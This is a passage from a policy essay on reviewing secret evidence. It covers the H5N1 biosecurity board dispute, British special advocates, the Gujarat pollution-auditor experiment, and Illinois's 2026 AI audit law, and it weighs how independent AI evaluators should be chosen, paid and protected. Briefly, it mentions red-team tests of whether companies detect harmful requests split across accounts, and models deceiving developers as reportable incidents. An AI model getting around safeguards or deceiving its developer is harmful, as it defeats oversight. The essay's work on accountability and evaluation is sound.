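NIH posted the board's report the day after the letter leaked. Several members told CTV News that they had not approved its final wording. The report included the minority's scientific reasons but not its complaints about the meeting, which became public only through the leak. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, then asked Keim and Fauci about the letter at the hearing. NIH at first refused to give journalists Patterson's reply, but released it after sending it to Congress.

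The leak therefore got critics a public answer, which is one of Pettit's conditions for contestation. But it was risky, because Osterholm had written the letter for people who were allowed to know what happened in the closed meeting, and it mentioned further unpublished work by Fouchier that might raise the same concerns. An official statement of dissent, unlike a leaked letter, can go through a security check before release.

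### The replacement of long-serving members

The board met once more in November 2012, then did not meet again for well over a year. On 13 July 2014 its executive director emailed 11 of the 23 voting members to say that NIH had found replacements for them. These 11 were the last of the original members from 2005. Begley and Morgan report that they included nearly everyone with experience of the H5N1 dispute.

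NIH described the change as routine rotation and said it had renewed these members' terms several times. In CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*, Relman admits to "some suspicion" that members' positions had played a part, but offers no objective evidence. Keim, who also lost a seat, rejected the idea. Imperiale, who had favoured publishing both papers, left along with Relman, so the departures don't look like a purge of dissenters. Routine turnover may also keep a panel from growing too close to the officials it advises.

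The board's long gap between meetings is harder to defend. According to Reuters (2014), its charter required two meetings a year, and NIH said it had not needed the board. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, blamed delays in a federal policy on risky research. NIH could stop the board from giving advice without dismissing anyone, because the board could act only when the government asked it to. Members of the EU's AI panel can start work on a warning without being asked, although the Commission decides whether to reappoint them.

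### Later disclosure and debate

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Virologists everywhere could then examine the evidence that had divided the board. Publication met Gutmann and Thompson's condition that people get a later chance to challenge secret evidence. But a challenge could no longer change the decision, because nobody can take back a published method. Publication also couldn't settle the whole dispute, because the likelihood of misuse depends on what other people will do as well as on what a paper contains.

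The debate changed how officials handled later research. A policy announced on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, required federal agencies to look for such risks in the projects they ran or funded, instead of waiting for a finished paper. Fauci told the Senate that a check of 381 outside grants and contracts at the institute had found ten of concern. Inglesby suggested explaining, without identifying the scientists, why those ten had raised concern and how officials had reduced the risks.

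In October 2014 the government paused funding for selected experiments on influenza and two other viruses and asked the NSABB to advise on how to assess the experiments' risks and benefits. Osterholm had told Reuters that summer that the lack of such an assessment was one of the field's biggest gaps.

In draft advice that the Center for Health Security (2022) called important, the board later recommended that the government share a summary of the main factors and decisions in its reviews of risky research. The public could then learn why reviewers reached a decision without relying on a leaked letter from a board member.

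## Security-cleared lawyers in closed British courts

When the bird flu board met in March 2012, nobody had the job of arguing against the officials who had chosen the speakers. British courts give that job to a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, in certain cases where the government relies on evidence that its opponent may not see. The advocate reads the evidence and argues for the excluded person. Whereas a cleared reviewer gives a verdict on the evidence, a special advocate challenges the government's use of it and leaves the decision to a judge, who also reads it.

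### How a closed case works

Lawyers call this a closed material procedure. It began with deportation cases, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to ordinary civil claims, such as claims that British agencies were complicit in torture. The High Court judge Martin Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, and the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Duncan Ouseley, describe the main steps:

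1. Once the government has applied for a closed procedure, the Attorney General, its chief legal adviser, can appoint a special advocate. The excluded person nearly always chooses which one.
2. Before seeing any closed material, the advocate can discuss the case freely with the person and the person's ordinary lawyers.
3. The government hands over the closed material. From then on, the advocate may not contact them about the case without permission, and officials check each message for secrets. They can still write to the advocate.
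4. The advocate argues that the person should see more of the material, in full or as a gist, and can press the government to search for more. The judge rules on any dispute.
5. At a closed hearing, the advocate questions witnesses and challenges the government's case. The judge then writes an open judgment and puts any reasoning that would damage national security in a closed one.

The third step harms the person's case most. Suppose a closed file contains an allegation that a man met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 3 May. He was in hospital in Cardiff that day and could easily prove it. The special advocate can look for contradictions in the file but can't ask the man where he was, because the question would reveal the allegation. A gist that gave the date and place would let the man answer, and could still protect the name of any informant.

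### How courts came to require a gist

Britain started with cleared reviewers. Until the late 1990s, someone facing deportation on national security grounds could take their case only to an advisory panel, which read the secret evidence and advised the home secretary. The person could not bring a lawyer, and the home secretary did not have to follow the panel's advice or reveal it. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), which concerned a Sikh activist the government wanted to deport to India, the European Court of Human Rights found this inadequate. The court pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses in the person's absence.

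Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that could overrule the home secretary and hear from special advocates. A 2001 Act let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. According to Chamberlain, some detainees refused to take part in their own appeals because they distrusted advocates appointed by the same law officers who advised the ministers detaining them. In 2005 a parliamentary committee recommended letting excluded people choose their advocates, and the government agreed.

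In February 2009 the European court held in *A and Others v United Kingdom*, a case about these detentions, that a special advocate could make up for the secrecy only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. If the open material contained only general assertions and the case rested mainly on closed evidence, the hearing was unfair. In June the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this to control orders, which placed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. Its decision, *AF (No 3)*, requires the government to give the person a gist full enough to answer the essential allegations, even if the sources and details stay secret. A government that won't disclose that much has to drop the allegation or risk losing the case.

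The requirement to disclose a gist does not cover every closed case. It generally does not apply to deportation appeals, because the European right to a fair trial does not extend to them. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and alleged discrimination. The Law Gazette reported that Fahad Ansari, a solicitor whose work phone the police had seized and copied, tried to rely on the requirement in 2026 but failed to force disclosure. Where it does not apply, the government has to disclose only what would not damage national security, according to Solicitors Journal's *Ansari v Chief Constable of North Wales Police*. The courts have therefore insisted on a gist mainly where the state severely restricts someone's liberty.

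### What the Ouseley review found

Parliament required a review of the 2013 Act as soon as reasonably practicable after its fifth anniversary in June 2018. The government did not appoint Ouseley until February 2021. He finished within a year, and the government took almost another year to publish the report.

In the Act's first five years, ministers and other parties applied for a closed procedure 54 times. Judges granted most of the applications and later revoked none of those they had granted. No claim for damages reached a full trial, since nearly all settled. Special advocates called expert witnesses in only one case.

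Ouseley concluded that the Act was meeting its aims and that Parliament's fears about it had generally not come true. Under the older rules, a court usually left secret evidence out of the case, which could make a claim impossible to prove or defend. Campaigners who challenged arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal, and Ouseley thought their success clearly depended on closed material. Chamberlain, then their barrister, thought they would probably have lost without it.

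That is good evidence that a closed procedure can help the excluded side. The totals are harder to interpret because they don't show how often a special advocate changed a judge's mind. Judges may have granted most applications because the government applied only when it had a strong case, as Ouseley believed, or because they deferred to it too readily. An outsider couldn't tell which without seeing the closed evidence. Ouseley had long experience of these hearings and could read closed judgments, but that made him another cleared reviewer. His terms of reference also didn't let him consider whether the procedure should exist.

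### The special advocates' own criticisms

Special advocates are among the system's most persistent critics. In 2012, fifty of them said that ministers had not justified extending it to other civil cases, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government has still not made case for “inherently unfair” secret trials* (2012). In 2021, 33 advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the Act, sent Ouseley a joint critique, which they needed official clearance to publish. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that they requested clearance on 8 June and received a reply on 24 June, six days before the deadline for evidence.

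The advocates told Ouseley that their power to call experts was largely illusory. The government vetted each advocate for secrets they already knew, which could take weeks and rule out the excluded party's first choice without explanation. In 2012, ministers had promised a searchable database of closed judgments, but the advocates never got to use it. Ouseley found a library of closed judgments in the Royal Courts of Justice that no advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used.

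Their complaint about settlements seems particularly serious because so many cases settle. The government negotiates knowing how strong the closed evidence is, but the claimant doesn't, and the special advocate, who also knows, is normally not allowed into the talks. Ouseley saw that this could be unfair and recommended letting advocates attend.

By April 2024 the government had still not replied to his 20 recommendations. Twenty-five special advocates, including 16 senior barristers, then told the Attorney General that they would accept no new appointments. They made up most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). The government replied six weeks later in *Closed material procedure* (2024), rejecting four recommendations outright and accepting most of the others at least in part.

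| Ouseley's recommendation | The government's response |
|---|---|
| Let special advocates attend settlement talks | Rejected, because they would have little to do there and might put secrets at risk |
| Let them raise arguments based on closed material that the person's own lawyers don't know about | Accepted |
| Create a database of summaries of closed judgments quickly | Accepted, without a date |
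| Fix shortages of staff, training and premises urgently | Accepted in general terms, with work under way on an office in Belfast |
| Publish guidance on vetting advocates, which need not happen for every appointment | Said that guidance existed and that every appointment needed vetting |

Angus McCullough, a special advocate for more than twenty years, expressed "profound disappointment" at the government's response in *Washed-up* (2024). He criticised it as vague about dates and practical steps, and said the government had resisted discussing it with the advocates beforehand.

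The advocates' refusal mattered because the government can't normally use closed evidence at a contested hearing without one of them. METR has no comparable leverage, because a company could usually release a model even if METR refused to review it.

### The removal of an advocate's files

A recent case shows how vulnerable a security-cleared lawyer can be. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government, alleging that its intelligence agencies supplied questions for his CIA interrogations when they knew, or should have known, that he was being tortured. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, still had closed files from a similar case, although she had twice asked officials to collect them. She used the files to argue for a wider search for documents, and Chamberlain ruled in her favour in December 2025.

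Lawyers at MI6, the foreign intelligence service, then pressed for the files' immediate return. On 20 January 2026 government staff went to Toney's offices while she was away. After her colleagues let them in, the government staff took papers from her safe and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the visitors was on the legal team defending the government against al-Libi. Intelligence lawyers had also discussed reporting Toney to her vetting officer, her professional regulator or the Attorney General.

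Chamberlain found no unlawful entry and no improper motive. The staff had sealed the papers, and the opposing lawyers had not read them. But he found that Toney's use of the files in al-Libi's case had directly caused the agencies' sudden urgency, and that nobody had ever had grounds to suggest she was acting improperly. The head of the government's legal service apologised for "a collective failure".

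Toney's opponents had influence over her storage, her computer and potentially her clearance. An AI evaluator who works on a company's premises with a company laptop is in a similar position. Toney, however, could go to a judge, who ordered the return of everything within three weeks. If a company cuts off an evaluator's access, the evaluator has no such recourse unless a contract or law provides it.

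### Senator Rockefeller's letter

Clearance is much less useful to someone without such a role. In July 2003 American officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about a secret programme to monitor communications without court warrants, but did not allow him to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. That day Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it in December 2005, after *The New York Times* had revealed the programme.

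Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, accused Rockefeller of feigning helplessness, since senators have many ways to put pressure on the executive. The criticism has some merit, because Rockefeller could have objected more forcefully in private. But he couldn't assess the programme's technology or legality alone, and nobody had to rule on his objection. The administration could still truthfully say that it had informed members of Congress.

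A special advocate has legal training, time to study the documents and a judge who must rule on the arguments. An AI company that briefs one trusted outsider for an afternoon puts that person in a position closer to Rockefeller's.

### An invented example for AI

No country appears to use special advocates to argue about the safety of AI models, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a law bars a company from releasing a highly capable model until a tribunal accepts that the model is safe enough. The company relies on a secret test of whether the model helps untrained people plan work with a dangerous virus. The tribunal appoints a cleared advocate to argue against release, assisted by a cleared virologist and a cleared statistician.

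Before opening the file, the advocate asks outside scientists what usually goes wrong with such tests. Several warn that the tests often have too few participants. The advocate then reads in the file that 30 people used the model and 30 used only an internet search. Six people with the model produced a sound plan, compared with three without it. The company says the difference was due to chance. The advocate replies that the test was too small to show this, and asks the tribunal to publish the figures, since they would not help an attacker. The tribunal publishes a gist containing the figures and both arguments.

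Any statistician can now check the advocate's point. If the model doubled people's success rate from 10% to 20%, a test of this size would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. For an 80% chance, the company would need about 200 people in each group. This problem would have stayed hidden if the public had been told only that the test supported the company's claim.

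A good reviewer might have noticed it too, but the advocate's whole job is to look for weaknesses. The advocate would also contest the secrecy. METR judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, but it was nobody's job to argue that the public should see the redacted text.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The gist requirement works in court because the government needs the secret evidence to win. If it refuses to disclose enough, it may have to do without that evidence. An AI company that can release a model without anyone's permission loses nothing by withdrawing its evidence. The example therefore depends on the tribunal's power to refuse a release. The advocate would also need a right to demand unfavourable results that the company had left out.

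An AI safety judgment doesn't affect any single person the way a closed hearing affects a detainee. The public includes people who fear an attack and people who want to use the model, as became clear when the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The company already argues for release, so it makes some sense to appoint an advocate against it. But it isn't obvious who should choose that advocate. Public-interest groups could nominate someone from a cleared list, but they would often disagree, and most people at risk would never have heard of the nominee.

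These proceedings can also be slow. Al-Libi began his claim in November 2022, and in early 2026 the parties were still arguing about the disclosure of documents. That pace would be far too slow for reviewing an AI model. A tribunal could set a limit of a few weeks, but that would leave the advocate less time to commission new tests.

A deeper problem is that the dispute is scientific. The man in the hospital knew where he had been, so only he needed to see the gist. Any of thousands of scientists could be the one able to spot a flaw in a virus experiment, and that person might need to know exactly which laboratory step the model had corrected, which could be hazard information. If the tribunal applied *AF (No 3)* strictly, a company whose evidence was convincing but too dangerous ever to publish might be unable to release its model at all. A more workable rule might let the advocate choose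 a second group of cleared scientists to examine the details that the gist had to leave out.

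## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In a closed British court, the excluded person nearly always chooses the lawyer who challenges the government's evidence. AI companies usually choose the reviewers who judge their own evidence, and some, like OpenAI, also offer to pay them. Companies in many other industries choose and pay their auditors too. Economists have measured how this affects auditors' pollution reports in the Indian state of Gujarat.

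### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this arrangement for about half of the plants in the study.

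Under the existing system, the regulator certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

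The study covered 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
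4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They found that 44% of these readings broke the legal limit, but the auditors had reported fewer than 16% as violations. The gap was wider for dust and soot in chimney gases, where the colleges found violations in 59% of readings and the auditors in 7%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than either a failure or a very low reading.

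Under the old rules, the share of readings that passed was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in independent checks. Under the new rules, the difference was about 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

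The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters put less into the water. Part of this estimate depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was only slightly too high. Accurate audits seem to have changed the behaviour of plants that expected the regulator to act on the results.

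The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Central payment does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. A law that copied only one of these changes might not achieve an 80% improvement.

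### From factory readings to AI risk

Pollution is much easier to check than AI risk, because two people can sample the same chimney two weeks apart with the same kind of instrument and compare the numbers. METR made two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon that were far apart, and it trusted neither. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from the advocacy group Fathom, points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input and may behave differently after an update. So a second evaluator can get a different result even if the first did nothing wrong.

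Repeat checks could still work for parts of an AI audit that don't require anyone to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of the model, or read the logs to see whether a safeguard was switched on. It could also check the count in a staff survey, as METR did with Anthropic's.

Another difference is that there are few AI companies. In Gujarat, if each reading independently had a 20% chance of being checked, the colleges had an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten invented readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if a regulator rechecked 20% of annual AI audits, it would recheck each company only once every five years on average. Rechecking a few items in every audit would make more sense.

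Bias in AI audits would probably also take a different form. Auditors in Gujarat apparently made up numbers. Nobody has shown that an AI evaluator has done this, and one that favored a company would more likely choose an easy test or accept a weak explanation. Repeating an easy test would not expose the bias, so we can infer little from the 80% figure about how much similar reforms would improve AI audits. But this is hardly a reason to let companies choose their auditors, since removing the incentive to be lenient matters more when leniency is hard to detect.

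A defender of the current system could say that AI evaluators depend on their reputations, because there are so few of them and their reports attract so much attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with only a few auditors, but add that recent American experience in finance suggests it isn't enough without regulation.

### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. California and New York had already passed laws on transparency and reporting but had not required audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, Illinois will require companies to hire an auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

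Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has met its duties to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, summarise its risk assessments, and avoid misleading statements about them. The auditor also examines the company's internal controls, including whether the managers in charge of safety have real authority. This is useful but narrower than checking whether a model is safe, so a company that set itself a low standard and met it could get a good audit.

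The company chooses the auditor and can pay it. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But the company can replace a strict auditor the next year. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client or require companies to change auditors periodically. It requires auditors to be competent and to follow generally accepted standards, but it doesn't create a body to license them or inspect their work.

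The rules on access are stronger. The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. METR had no such right at Anthropic. To protect secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. However, the Act refers to "materials" and does not mention testing the model, so a company might argue that the auditor needs only documents.

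Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe their methods and be signed by the lead auditor. The company may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The auditor also checks compliance with this redaction rule, so it could object if the company had cut too much from its framework or risk summaries. But nobody is assigned to check the cuts to the audit report itself, at least until the next audit.

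State officials also get the redacted version. The company sends it to the Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the Act lets the company redact any copy they ask to see. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit but has no routine right to it under the Act. This is a serious weakness, because the official who decides whether to act on a bad audit may know no more about it than the public does.

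An unfavorable audit has no automatic consequences. The auditor describes any serious failures and recommends improvements, but the Act doesn't require the company to adopt them or reply. Nobody has the power under the Act to stop a release, and private citizens can't sue. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, misleads the public or skips the audit. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that only just exceeds the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity might worry a company more than the penalty.

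| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | The AI company, but not according to the result |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, with little real oversight | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody in particular |
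| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |
| What the regulator receives | The auditor's report | The auditor's report | A redacted report |
| What can follow from violations | Fines, closure or loss of utilities | The same | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois's rules for choosing and paying auditors are much closer to Gujarat's old rules than to its new ones. Illinois is more open, because outsiders can read a signed report and look into the people who wrote it. But they have no second set of measurements to compare it with, like the one that exposed the auditors in Gujarat.

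### Proposals for stronger rules

Six months before Illinois passed its law, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of AI companies, led a large group of researchers in proposing stricter terms. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) agree that payment should not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report.

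The proposed rules would stop audit firms from relying on one client for a large part of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, though a higher limit might be necessary here because there are so few frontier AI companies. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before taking certain roles. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company in its report. That rule would have helped with the evidence Anthropic left out of its risk report, because a reviewer could have demanded the evidence and told readers if Anthropic refused.

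The group also wants a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It could set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law, and the inspections could provide some of the checking that repeat readings provided in Gujarat.

Another proposal, from Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance that would help readers judge how far to trust an audit. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. The second requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach the top two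 levels. Readers of an attestation marked "level one" would at least know that the auditor had taken much of the company's information on trust.

Who should pay is less clear. The group considers insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, and payments from businesses that use AI in risky settings. It doesn't choose among them, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is weaker for the worst catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer could pay.

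Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pool their money in a common fund, starting with a contribution through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, though the researchers there raised the money for the study themselves. A fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on any single company. But if each company could still decide which evaluator to let in, it could keep looking for a lenient one.

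Evaluators have also tried to set terms together. METR, AVERI, the research organisation RAND and five other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, under this standard, AEF-1, payment can't depend on results and evaluators have to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a company. Evaluators also choose their own methods and measures instead of just confirming the company's approach.

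The Forum recommends its standard, AEF-1, as a baseline for contracts. If the best-known evaluators all insist on it, a company that wants one of their names on a report will have to accept it, but a company that would take a report from any evaluator can go elsewhere. The Illinois law could make that harder, because it requires auditors to follow "best practices" and a court might eventually decide that these include AEF-1. Evaluators have an interest in this outcome, since stricter audit rules would bring them work. Several of AVERI's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research.

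Changing who pays would not be enough to make evaluators independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that an evaluator free to publish may depend on precarious infrastructure, while one with ample resources may face restrictions. METR refuses AI companies' money but still needs their permission to see unreleased models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the whole practice of evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. It warns that evaluation on their terms, including by evaluators who work inside them, could come to seem normal. An evaluator would be in a much stronger position if someone other than the company assigned it and the law gave it access.

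### The companies' case for choosing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives several reasons why developers might want to choose their own assessors. According to the Forum, few organisations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, and the quality of their methods varies. Developers therefore bring in assessors when they expect the tests to be informative, given the assessors' qualifications and the risk in question. Assessors should prove that they can protect secrets before they receive any, and then see only the minimum they need. The tests also take a lot of time and computing power.

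The Forum does not discuss random assignment, but most of these points count against a simple version of it. A virologist may be unable to test whether a model can break into a computer network. OpenAI adds that many early evaluations treated models like chatbots, while current models use tools and work through long tasks. An assigned auditor who didn't know how to set up such a task might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless, and so be more lenient than a chosen one.

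Experts are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI evaluation. Some experts also own shares in AI companies, so strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work on an audit without leading it, as long as they disclosed their shares.

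Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business. A company could also be allowed to veto one firm, for instance over poor security, without gaining much control over the result. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit a company and one of them is lenient. If the company chooses, it can hire the lenient firm every year. If a regulator draws a firm at random, the chance of getting the lenient one is 20%. If the company first vetoes a strict firm, the chance rises only to 25%. With a veto and a fresh draw each year, the chance of getting the lenient firm three years in a row is under 2%.

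Choosing the auditor by lot works only if there are several qualified firms. For some biological tests there may be just one or two, so a draw would achieve little. The auditor's independence would then depend mostly on rules about payment, inspection and publication.

A company can reasonably worry that an assigned auditor will leak its secrets, since each organisation with access is another target for thieves and an auditor may later work with a competitor. But an auditor chosen by the company carries the same risks. The restrictions Illinois allows on copying and note-taking would work equally well with an assigned auditor, and an oversight body could test an audit firm's security before adding it to the list.

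Companies would probably worry more about who assigns the auditor. An official who could send a hostile auditor to a disfavoured company would have a new way to punish it. Drawing auditors at random from a public list protects fairly well against this, because the official doesn't choose which auditor a company gets.

The cost is harder to judge. In Gujarat, the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,300 per plant. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where an audit costs far more and the main benefit might be preventing a disaster. Brundage and colleagues concede that small companies might drop a product rather than pay for an audit. The Illinois law avoids most of this problem by covering only companies with large revenues.

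### Protection for uninvited researchers

Better rules on who chooses, pays and oversees vetted reviewers would improve their reviews, but the process would still exclude people nobody selected, such as a microbiologist who happens to know why a laboratory test is misleading.

Other proposals would help researchers who test released models without an invitation. At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. An uninvited researcher can choose a different test. But a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so the researcher risks losing an account or facing legal action.

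Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", which are company promises or laws that protect people who do safety research in good faith. They would cover only people who follow established good practice, so that someone who caused harm could not escape liability by calling it research. Some tests almost require an uninvited researcher. For example, a criminal might split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. To test whether a company would notice this, a researcher has to look like an ordinary customer, because special treatment from the company would spoil the test.

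A safe harbor lets researchers look for flaws, but it doesn't oblige anyone to respond to what they find. To get a response, researchers need somewhere to report their findings. The Illinois General Assembly has created a limited channel by letting the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These are mostly cases in which someone has already been harmed, along with some in which a model deceives its developer. A researcher who found a reliable way to get weapon instructions from a model, before anyone had used the method, would probably have nothing to report under this definition. Officials must review companies' reports but may ignore those from the public. The Act protects certain employees from retaliation, but not outside researchers.

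A better channel would accept reports of flaws before they hurt anyone and pass them to every developer whose models might share the flaw. Each developer would have to reply by a deadline. The channel would publish the report and the reply once the developer had fixed the flaw, or after a set period if it hadn't. Security researchers already report software flaws in roughly this way. The delay would keep hazardous information private for a while, and the duty to reply would give critics something close to the forum Pettit describes, which must respond to them.

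Uninvited researchers would still have no access to unreleased models or confidential files. But the channel could also send their reports to the company's auditor, who could check whether the company already knew about the flaw and what it had done about it. This would let an outsider prompt a cleared reviewer to investigate, which hardly any current arrangements allow.
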